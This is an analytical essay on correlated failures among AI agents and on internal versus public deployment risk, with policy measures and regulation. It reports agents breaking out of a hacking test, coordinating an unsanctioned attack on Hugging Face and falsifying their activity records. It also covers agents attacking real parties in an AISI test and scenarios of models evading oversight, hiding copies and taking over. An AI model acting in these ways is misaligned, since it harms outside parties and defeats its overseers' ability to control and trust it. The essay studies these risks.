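The hacking test that OpenAI's agents broke out of in July 2026 involved tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates the strongest AI models, and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reconstructed what happened. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that some of them had set up without permission. About 700 of these agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted several days.

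The attacking agents wanted to pass the test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, so they looked for a general method of fooling the automatic scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. They had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would check the record of their actions for cheating. The investigators understand that OpenAI used no such scorer. This shared mistake made the agents' shared aim more dangerous, because they went to great lengths to get round a check that did not exist.

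The agents' behaviour was more uniform at the height of the attack than the figure of 700 out of 1,200 suggests. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, up from about 20% before one agent reported a breakthrough. But the board's users were a small and untypical minority of the agents in the test. Most found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so they were already misbehaving before they read any messages.

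The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting anything on Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a real person to get access to some data, another objected and the first gave up the idea. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. So these agents, whose goals were alike, were willing to act on each other's behalf, unlike the agents in Anthropic's experiment, whose goals conflicted.

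This readiness may come partly from training agents to take orders from other agents. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that this training played an important part. Companies have good commercial reasons to continue it, because agents that work well in teams can take on larger jobs.

About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, though OpenAI had switched off its hacking filters for the test. The attack can't show how copies of one model behave on their own, because the agents had read one another's messages before they joined. Agents persuading one another could produce the same numbers as a shared flaw. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it misled them about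 agents of its own kind.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience on a smaller scale in the same month. It gave one security challenge to seven models in 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted outside the test against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

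Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The choice of model clearly mattered, but copies of the same model behaved differently on the same challenge.

The 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often a copy would misbehave. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used what it had left in public, so the nine runs were not independent. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though some agents overstepped even when the instructions were sound.

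A flaw can be dangerous without affecting every copy. If a fifth of a million agents misbehaved on the same day, those 200,000 would be more than any company's support staff could handle. But all million would first have to meet the condition that triggers the flaw, and most customers' agents will never see an unsolvable hacking challenge.

### Why customers' agents are harder to turn

Customers' agents work under very different conditions from those in the two tests. They have no common channel, most have permission to do only a few things, and users, employers, software vendors and banks all have reasons to watch them.

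Without a communication channel, agents find it harder to cooperate. In July the agents divided the work, passed on discoveries and reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent of similar ability could have reached. Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected their agents in mid-2026, so most customers' agents could do only what each could do alone. But OpenAI had also meant its agents to be isolated, and the agents in AISI's test left messages for one another on a public website that any agent with internet access could read. Copies also need no channel if they simply respond to the same event in the same way.

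Narrow permissions limit what any one agent can do, whatever its aim, provided that the systems around it enforce them. But if a million agents each control a different inbox, together they control a million inboxes without having to break into any.

Many observers help most against a flaw that appears occasionally, because the first few cases give people time to look for others. In AISI's test an outsider stopped the most serious attempt, and in July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. But each customer sees only its own agents and may dismiss a single odd action as a bug. The records that customers rely on may also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they studied had falsified parts of their own activity records, though the trials were small.

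Monitoring is least useful if the trigger is an event that has never happened before and the agents misuse permissions they already have. If a flaw led agents to delete their users' files on the day a war broke out, people would have no earlier incidents to learn from and perhaps only minutes to react. Users whose agents also managed their backups could lose everything, while those with backups that no agent could reach would lose a day's work.

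## Measures that act on the whole population of agents

A bank's tests can show that its own agent rarely errs, but not whether other banks' agents will err on the same day. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warns that changes in shared models can affect many firms at once, "with impacts that may not be visible within any one firm", as Reed and colleagues quote it. Someone therefore has to see many customers' agents together to find a shared failure, and limiting it requires measures that change how the whole population behaves. Most of these measures are still proposals, so the evidence for them comes mainly from finance, ordinary software and simple calculations.

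### Releasing updates in stages

A provider can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a few customers first and checking the results before giving it to the rest. In the earlier example, an update makes customer-service agents approve 51% of refund requests instead of 50%, at ten thousand shops with a thousand requests a day each. No single shop would notice, because chance alone typically moves its daily rate by about 1.6 percentage points. But if the provider updates only 100 shops and pools their results, it has 100,000 requests after one day, and chance typically moves the pooled rate by less than 0.2 points. The provider could then detect the fault after 1,000 extra refunds instead of 100,000.

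A trial works only if customers let the provider see what their agents approved and someone thinks to compare refund rates. OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o on some users first and still released it. A trial is also unlikely to reveal a fault with a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs on one day in a thousand, a two-week trial has a 1.4% chance of including it.

To reverse an update quickly, the provider has to keep the old version available, which ties up computing capacity. Trout and colleagues point out that retiring a widely used model can change the risks of many businesses at once, so providers should probably withdraw models in stages too. The main drawback of staging is delay. When an update repairs a security flaw that attackers already exploit, each day of delay leaves the remaining customers exposed.

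Customers could also ask AI providers for advance notice of model updates. The FCA already requires financial firms to make their outsourcing suppliers disclose any development that could materially affect the service, and suppliers responded by writing special contract terms for the financial industry. Reed and colleagues expect AI providers to resist making promises about what agents will do, but promising notice of a new version should be easier.

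### Limits and halts

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. In the earlier example, where each faulty report leads to 1.8 more on average, the fault reaches the tenth step in ten minutes if each step takes a minute, and in ten hours if a rate limit stretches each step to an hour. The limit gives people time to step in, but if nobody does, the damage is the same. Cutting the number of agents that receive each report from three to one does more, because each faulty report then leads to only 0.6 more on average and the chain dies out.

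Trout and colleagues say that existing limits on requests to AI providers mainly manage each customer's load and were not designed to contain harm across a network of agents. They propose circuit breakers that would slow or isolate whole groups of agents when their behaviour becomes abnormal, much as an exchange halts trading. The nearest evidence comes from markets. In the 2010 Flash Crash, a five-second halt ended the worst of the fall, and buyers then returned. In Kohli's simulation, a cap on the agents' combined trading made the price falls they caused about a third smaller.

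Other kinds of work would be harder to halt than share trading, where all orders for a share reach a few exchanges and everyone can see the price. A model's provider sees agents' requests to the model but often not what happens afterwards, while a bank sees the payments but may not know which model is behind them. A halt also stops the agents that are working properly. In the last stage of the pharmacy example, a false alarm would leave 27% of the prescription checks undone, as an outage would. An attacker who could make agents look abnormal could cause such a halt on purpose. It would therefore be safer to start by slowing a small group of agents.

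Trout and colleagues also suggest firewalls that would keep malicious instructions from passing between different companies' agents. Researchers have shown that such instructions can copy themselves from one agent to the next, but as of July 2026 no such attack had lasted or caused a major loss.

### Using several models

A second provider helps far more against outages than against shared errors. Suppose each provider is unavailable 1% of the time. A company with one provider loses service for about 88 hours a year. If it can switch between two whose outages are independent, it loses about 53 minutes, a hundredth as much. Now suppose each provider's model answers 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.25% of questions. With the correlation of 0.42 that Chen measured between different models of similar accuracy, both are wrong on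 about 2.2%, which is slightly less than half the error rate of one model.

A company can also use the second model to detect the first model's errors. In a million decisions, these two models would disagree on about 55,000, and a company that had people review those could catch 55% of the first model's errors. About 22,000 errors would still get through because both models had made them. The company would also have to write and test instructions for two models, and it would gain less if the second were much weaker.

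Outages at two AI providers may not be independent either. Trout and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that the agent economy runs on, so a company's two AI providers may depend on the same data centres.

### Measuring how alike the agents are

An auditor could give every large provider's models the same realistic tasks and count how often they fail on the same ones. Researchers have mostly done this with quiz questions, but a useful audit would include customers' own instructions and tools. The audit would cost little compared with training a model.

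Regulators and insurers would also need to know who depends on what. Trout and colleagues list several figures that nobody tracks systematically, including how much traffic passes between agents and the share of agents that rely on the same cloud companies, tools and data sources. The list also includes the share of agents that rely on the same three model providers, which they put at over 80% of deployments, so the 80% is best treated as a rough estimate.

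Records of actual failures would help most, but companies have a reason not to collect them. Reed and colleagues explain that closely monitoring agents produces evidence that a regulator can use against a firm, while firms that monitor less can claim not to have known about problems. Trout and colleagues want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents, and they suggest a voluntary, anonymous database for lesser ones, like the one NASA runs for aviation safety.

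Someone would also have to analyse the records. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world work full-time on failures that emerge among many agents. The Mills Review recommends that the FCA use AI agents for supervision, including to spot risks that arise from shared technology. But the FCA's agents could have the same blind spots as the banks' agents.

### Consent for each action

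A bank could refuse any payment by an agent unless the agent proves whom it acts for and that the customer approved that specific payment. This would hinder both agents that attackers have tricked and agents with an unwanted aim, and it would slow a bank run. Barr asked banks to do much the same. The technology for this is incomplete. Trout and colleagues note that Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, is meant for one organisation's internal use and does not let a company verify an unknown agent from outside.

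Customers would tire of approving every payment, so banks might ask for approval only above a certain amount. But an amount that is safe for each customer may not be safe for the whole population. If payments up to $500 needed no approval, an attacker who controlled a million customers' agents could steal $500 million with one payment from each. Banks would also need to limit the total that all customers' agents can move without approval.

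Requiring the customer's consent doesn't help when the customer trusts a mistaken agent. If, on the same morning, a million agents wrongly advise their customers to sell, many of those customers will consent.

### People who can still do the work

Fallback capacity helps no matter why the agents stop, including when they are halted or deliberately shut down. But most companies, like the pharmacy chain that let its pharmacists go, will keep too little unless a regulator, insurer or customer insists on more.

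Staff also have to practise working without agents. A company that did this one day in twenty would lose about 5% of the savings from its agents, and would find out whether its people could still do the job. But if it practised alone, it would not discover that other companies were counting on the same temporary staff, so companies that share an agent provider would sometimes have to practise on the same day.

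The EU's AI Act could make this more urgent. According to Reed and colleagues, the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to suspend them if they have reason to think that risks may exist. A fault in a widely used model could therefore lead all the organisations relying on it to suspend their systems and need their fallbacks at once.

Financial authorities have begun to discuss joint failures of this kind. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, wrote to the G20's finance ministers. The board called for stronger recovery measures for when several institutions fail at once, and for coordinated rules on releasing the most advanced models, according to *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026). Bailey's main concern about these models in the letter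 was that they could make cyberattacks faster and cheaper, which is a different danger from customers' agents failing together.

### How insurers treat a shared provider

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of an agent failure that costs $1 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the failures are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $130 million. Now suppose that half the customers use the same provider, and that 0.4 percentage points of their 1% risk come from a fault at that provider that would affect all of them at once. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year on average, but about once in 250 years it has to pay more than $5 billion.

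Insurers call this *accumulation risk*, and Trout and colleagues divide it into three categories. A *single point of failure* is something many customers depend on, such as a model provider, a cloud company or a popular application. For example, researchers found one flaw that exposed sensitive customer data in every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product. A *correlation* risk is an outside event that raises losses among otherwise separate customers, such as an attack that works on every model or a court ruling that makes companies liable for more of what their agents do. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. *Systemic* risks are losses that arise from interactions between agents, including cascades.

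The three providers behind the 80% are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Trout and colleagues argue that a joint failure at any of them is less likely to reach everyone because each provider sells several families of models with different weaknesses, and because most companies that build applications keep a backup with another provider. They give no figures for either factor. Having several model families gave little protection in the Claude outage of 23 November, and a backup provider does little against mistakes that the providers' models share. They also argue that rapid change is an underrated protection, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives hidden faults less time to build up.

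For now, insurers mostly avoid the risk. Many existing policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses from agents that the insurers never priced. Some insurers have begun to exclude such losses, for example those from a large outage at a model provider, and they limit cover to tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues call exclusions and low limits "blunt (but effective)". They protect insurers but leave customers to bear the loss from a joint failure, which is the loss they most need help with.

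The paper recommends that insurers estimate the size of loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years, as they do for hurricanes. They would have little data, but the paper notes that insurers of nuclear power stations assessed the risk of accidents with remarkable accuracy in the 1970s on very limited data, partly because they sent engineers to inspect the plants. AI agents would be harder to assess, however, because the technology changes every few months. Insurers have also made other industries safer, for example by paying for crash tests of cars. They could similarly offer cheaper cover to companies that keep a second provider or rehearse working without agents.

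### Rules that count users

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers only risks that are specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced and that have a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or harmful effects. The explanatory text before the Act's articles is broader. According to the Commission's *Recital 111* page, a model may present systemic risk because of its capabilities *or* its reach.

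The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model that it finds to have an equivalent impact, using criteria that include how many businesses and individuals use it. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from before the rules took effect, the Commission wrote that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach. It has also said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, which matters for agents.

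The Commission can therefore act on reach, but it doesn't have to. The largest providers' flagship models probably exceed the threshold. A small, cheap model that thousands of companies use for routine work may not, yet it could be just as much a common cause of failure. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the EU should drop the restriction to the most advanced models. Their main example is invented facts, which can do widespread harm but which the Act's rules for general-purpose models hardly cover. Their test for systemic risk considers scale, the connections through which harm spreads, harm to whole groups, and whether the harm can be undone.

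A threshold based on training computation has one clear advantage over one based on the number of users, because developers know before they finish training whether they will cross it, so their duties can begin before release. The number of users is known only after people have come to depend on the model.

Even for a designated model, the provider's duties mainly concern the model itself. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The Act's original definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to property, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a fault cost each of ten thousand shops a few refunds a day, it might not count as a serious incident at any of them.

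### Suppliers that finance depends on

Financial regulators come closer to addressing the problem because they look at how many firms depend on a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act treats technology suppliers to finance as critical infrastructure. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with various scenarios, and practise handling incidents. Regulators also review it annually.

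The first four designations as critical third parties, in July 2026, went to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. On 17 November, Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported five more, which brought the total to nine: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Form3 said it runs its payment system on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

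Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Google is, but as a cloud company, and the regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic, which may not include its AI models. In July, Reed and colleagues had written that major AI providers were expected to join the list by the end of the year. One argument for waiting is that Barr knew of nobody who uses generative AI at scale to trade autonomously, but a regulator that waits until banks depend heavily on a model will be too late to influence how they came to depend on it.

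In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, published the first AI framework by a federal bank regulator. It guides examiners in reviewing a bank's use of AI, with closer attention where the consequences could be greater, but creates no new expectations and says examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk (Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026)). Examiners who follow it will assess AI one bank at a time.

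### What falls between the rules

Reed and colleagues argue that most regulation holds the user of an AI system responsible for risks that arise further back in the supply chain. A bank can't fix a model it did not build, and the developer has commercial reasons not to tell the bank everything. The UK regime also regulates suppliers, but regulators must then combine information from suppliers and hundreds of firms to recognise a danger that none of them reported. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have enough expertise, and suggest requiring the AI providers to do the analysis themselves. The providers know the models best and have the most to lose from a bad result. Microsoft, one of the nine designated suppliers, helped pay for their research.

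Reed and colleagues also warn that governments may object when another country regulates their companies, and that a provider could face contradictory rules from many countries. This is less of a problem in finance, where regulators already coordinate closely across borders. Other sectors have much weaker mechanisms for dealing with dependence on a few suppliers. If housing, tax and immigration offices all relied on one model, no regime like the one in finance would require the model's provider to rehearse a failure.

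The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. Supervisors could give every bank the same invented scenario of a day of bad news, ask it to run its agents on that scenario, and add up what the agents would sell. The total could reveal a shared response that no bank could find alone, but only to the kinds of scenario the supervisors had thought of.

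## Whether the greater danger is outside or inside the developer

Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and much of the research on catastrophic AI risk concerns what could go wrong in that period. A stress test of banks' agents would not cover these models, because banks cannot buy them yet.

### The case for danger inside

In early 2025, many AI companies' safety policies centred on testing models before release. METR's essay from that January, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, explains that this approach suits products such as cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger their users. METR accepts that it would also suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption. METR concedes too much here, because testing one copy can't show how many copies would fail on the same day, but its objection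 to the approach doesn't depend on this concession.

The objection is that a powerful model can cause harm as soon as it exists, even to people who have never used it. Thieves could steal the weights. Employees could secretly use the model for their own ends. A model with unwanted aims could sabotage research, copy its weights to computers the company doesn't control, or win over human supporters, perhaps while still in training. METR points out that scientists who study dangerous pathogens must take strict precautions long before anyone makes a product from their work.

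Stix, Pistillo et al. (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explain why the same model could be more dangerous inside the company than outside. Staff may use it without the filters that customers get, partly because filters make a model less useful and partly because a company has less commercial reason to protect staff from bad answers than to protect customers. Some researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse a request. Internal agents may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs, or alter the systems that monitor them. The company can use the model for AI research, so that it helps to build its successor.

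This last use could speed up progress a great deal. Stix and colleagues assume that better algorithms now cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. If a new model raises the yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold, the company makes a year's worth of progress at the old rate in half a year, because 9^(1/2) = 3. The successor may then speed up the work further. Stix and colleagues call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but it is a doubling. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, which would cut the time to four months.

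The example was hypothetical in 2025, but in November 2026 METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR guessed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. The estimate is based on well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress on less tidy work. METR also found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February (Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

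Stix and colleagues describe two ways a developer's own use of its model could end badly. In the first, a company tells a model to improve its AI research, and the model runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. It finds ways round some of them and training rewards the results, so it learns to avoid oversight in general. It might then hide copies of itself, weaken the monitoring, and try to get customers' copies to share its aims. In the second, the model follows instructions, but a few executives use it to gain power over a government. If the company speeds up its research through better software alone, it needs no new data centres, so outsiders might get no warning.

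Both scenarios are invented, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the public knows very little about how companies use their models internally. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has since shown that agents can escape from a developer's tests, but those agents were trying to pass a test rather than shape their successors.

### Who can see inside

Customers, journalists and researchers notice what a public model does, but they don't see how a developer uses a model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in how the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law deal with this problem.

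California and New York both require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. The federal bill would prohibit the release of models that don't comply, which would not affect a company that never releases its model.

The second gap is that internal models change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, training it on more company data and connecting it to more tools. By March the model can do far more, but the company may have had nothing to report, because no single adjustment was large and the company decides for itself what counts as a substantial change. Customers who depend on a stable product would probably object to such frequent changes, but a developer's own staff may welcome them.

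Finally, regulators depend on what the company tells them. In California, large developers send the state quarterly confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments. The summaries leave out the underlying data, and the state has no independent way to check them. The federal bill would let the government demand a model's code and weights, but it would first have to know that the model exists. Nuclear power stations, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

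The developer holds all the evidence about its internal agents and decides who sees it. The evidence about customers' agents is scattered among thousands of companies, and no one has put it together, so nobody has a full view of those agents.

Developers have begun to show outsiders more of how they use AI internally. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating the company's research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic also plans to place outside evaluators within the company, with access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

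The study in November showed both the value and the limits of this access. METR had about eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff, and concluded that the company's public risk report from August understated how fast progress was speeding up. METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. He may be right, but the public then has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of that evidence.

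### A disaster outside with its cause inside

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from AI Futures Notes, combines the two views in a simplified account of AI takeover. A company uses a model internally to develop a more capable one, then releases the new model to the public. If the new model wants to take over and can, it does. Otherwise the company uses it to develop the next model, and the cycle repeats.

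The author thinks a model needs less capability to take over once it is public than while it is still inside the company. The post doesn't explain why, but a public model presumably has far more copies, with access to many more systems. The disaster would therefore happen outside the company, but the author says it would be too late to prevent by then, because the earlier internal model that did the research would already have determined the new model's aims. In the fictional forecast AI 2027, an AI called Agent-4 builds a successor with unwanted aims. The successor wins the trust of company and government leaders by December 2027, but humanity doesn't die out until 2030.

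A company could in theory refuse to release such a model. The author expects this to fail, since the model might pass its safety tests by pretending to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people who oppose its release, or escape. Thieves might also steal the weights and deploy the model themselves. And the company and its government would be under great pressure to use something so valuable before a rival did.

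The post concludes that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Otherwise the public falls further behind the company's internal models, and governments, researchers and rival companies have less chance to understand them and respond. The author would prefer companies to release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research, because mistakes outside the company would matter less. The author is also wary of liability for harm and of some duties in the EU's AI Act and SB 53, because these could delay a model's release without affecting its use inside the company.

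The author is "far from confident" and discusses several objections. Criminals could use a public model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and delaying release probably reduces that risk in the short term. Rival companies could also use the model to speed up their own AI research, which the author thinks is plausibly the biggest drawback of early release.

The post doesn't consider accidents among customers' agents. A model too weak to take over the world could still make the same mistake at thousands of companies on the same day. Release is the lower-stakes test only while customers can manage without the model. They probably can today, because they have delegated little critical work to agents, but it gets harder as they delegate more.

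A reader commented under the post that the risk of a takeover from inside was probably much greater than from outside, but gave no reasons. The disagreement is partly about timing. Let T be the time it takes developers to get from a model that could take over from outside to one that could take over from inside, and let G be the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. Then

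outside danger comes first if G < T, and inside danger comes first if T < G

Suppose a company builds a model able to take over from outside nine months (T) before it builds one that could do so from inside, and releases each model six months (G) after building it. The public then receives the first model three months before the company has the second. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*), and according to the AI Futures post, the public still couldn't use it four months after its first internal use. Faster AI progress shifts the danger inside, because at twice the speed T falls to four and a half months, which is less than the six months before release.

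The formula also shows why the author worries about delay, since each month added to G keeps the more capable internal model out of public view for another month. But nobody has measured T, and the formula assumes that a model with unwanted aims acts as soon as it can. A model that expected to be released soon might wait, because people would then be less likely to stop it. One that expected its developer to replace it before release would have a reason to act early.

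### The same questions for both

The table compares customers' agents with a developer's own agents on six questions.

| | Customers' agents | The developer's own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Unknown, perhaps millions | About 30,000 at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform |
| Likeness of tasks | Varied, but with a great deal of programming | Mostly AI research and engineering |
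| Access | Many separate accounts and systems, a few per agent | Possibly the code, training and monitoring of the next model |
| Detection | Many observers, each with a view of a few agents | One company with a view of all of them |
| Switching off | Quick for the provider, but customers lose the work | Costs research time, unless the agents can prevent it |
| Worst outcome | Mass casualties and a deep recession, or loss of human control if the copies share an unwanted aim | Lasting control by a few people or by the AI itself |

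A larger number of copies does not by itself make the agents' errors more correlated, so a small group of agents with similar work can be less diverse than a much larger group with varied work. In the earlier example, two customers' agents faced the same question on 1% of days, which gave their failures a correlation of 0.008. If two internal agents faced the same question on 10% of days, the correlation would be 0.08. At these correlations, a million customers' agents would be equivalent to about 125 independent ones, and 30,000 internal agents to about 12. The percentages are invented for illustration.

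The real difference may be smaller, because customers also use agents mainly for programming. An Anthropic study found that agents were common in software development and rare elsewhere (The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). In mid-2026 Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was making about 2.6 million public code changes a week on GitHub, or 4.5% of the total (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

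The developer has an advantage in detection because it sees everything its agents do. According to Mint, an automatic monitor at Anthropic checks every action by the agents on this platform before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach a person.

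These figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed, or how many of those it blocked were harmless. But few customers check this much. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. However, experienced users interrupt it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

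Switching agents off should be less disruptive inside the developer than outside. When OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, the main drawback was slower research. If it had withdrawn the model behind millions of customers' agents, those customers would have had to do the work themselves or leave it undone. But an internal agent that helps to maintain the company's computers might have access to the systems that could stop it, which a customer's agent seldom has. METR adds that stopping the use of a model, inside or outside, doesn't remove the risk that someone steals it, and that only storing the weights securely or deleting them does.

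The worst outcomes that could start inside the developer would be harder to reverse than an accident outside it. In simulations, agents caused market falls of a few percentage points, and even a severe recession ends. If a few people or an AI system gained control of a government, there might be nobody left who could undo it. A loss of control through customers' agents could be just as permanent, but only if the agents shared an unwanted aim or people had slowly lost the ability to take the work back. No one has estimated the probability of both dangers by the same method, but someone who cares most about permanent harm has reason to worry more about the danger inside, even if accidents outside are much more likely.

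### What can happen without customers

Anthropic's 30,000 agents are enough to show that most of these dangers can arise without a great many customers, contrary to a strong form of the rival view. Copies inside one company can make the same mistake on the same day. Internal agents can start other agents and change code that they all use, so one agent's work becomes another's input. The company also delegates more over time. Mint reports that AI collaborated with people or led the work in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and according to The Next Web the company's human reviewers can no longer keep up with the code. If the model had an unwanted aim, the internal copies would also have it first.

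However, society doesn't depend on these agents. If all 30,000 stopped tomorrow, the next Claude would be delayed, but patients would still get their medicine. The agents also don't set off a market-wide spiral by all selling the same shares. The rival view's premises about shared models, shared errors, connected work and growing delegation can all hold within a developer, but a joint failure there would not by itself exceed what society can absorb, as the rival view also requires.

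The line between internal and external deployment is less clear when a developer also runs a service for the public. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, as saying that Grok would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to choose what users see. No customer operates this copy of Grok, so its use is internal by the usual definition. Yet if it developed a tendency to favour angry posts, or to bury reports about a bank in trouble, everyone on the network could be affected at once. The scale of a joint failure depends on how many people the model's decisions reach, regardless of who operates it.

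### One chain or several

Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of external use, because what a company does with its models determines what customers later get. On this view, the internal danger can lead to the external one. A flawed model used inside the company could help build a successor with the same flaw, and if the company's tests miss the flaw, release would spread it across many copies.

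If all these steps are necessary, the probability of a disaster is the product of their probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the internal model has a dangerous flaw, a 50% chance that its successor inherits it, a 20% chance that the tests miss it, and a 10% chance that it then causes a disaster among customers. The product is 0.1%. Halving any of these numbers halves the result, so it is more useful to ask which is easiest to reduce than to ask at which step the danger lies. The AI Futures post favours acting on the internal steps, on the ground that a sufficiently capable successor would resist later attempts to stop it. A staged release would mostly reduce the last number, and only for flaws that appear while few customers have the model.

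The single-chain view leaves out several dangers, though. Even if a developer's internal work were safe and its models had no unwanted aims, customers' agents could still misread the same document, stop in the same outage or sell in the same hour, and people could still forget how to do the work the agents do. Even if the developer never released a model, outsiders could steal it, staff could misuse it, and it could try to take over from inside the company. The single-chain view therefore explains shared unwanted aims well, but it explains accidents and gradual dependence poorly.

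The argument that the main danger is inside the developer depends on showing that an AI system can, without researchers noticing, pass an unwanted aim to a successor it helps build. There is little public evidence of this. Stix and colleagues cite experiments in which models schemed, or secretly pursued aims their developers didn't want, but the models were not very good at it. Those experiments also don't show that such aims pass from one model to the next. A developer could test this by planting a flaw in a small model, letting it help train another, and checking whether the second model has the flaw. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, so evidence about real internal research has to come from the companies.

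For the main danger to be outside the developer, internal use would have to fail to reveal the flaw first. The flaw's trigger would have to be almost absent inside the company and then reach many customers' agents at once, as a bank run or a sudden change in the tax rules would. This is plausible because internal agents spend most of their time on research and code, so months of internal use might reveal very little about what a model would do with a worried customer's savings.
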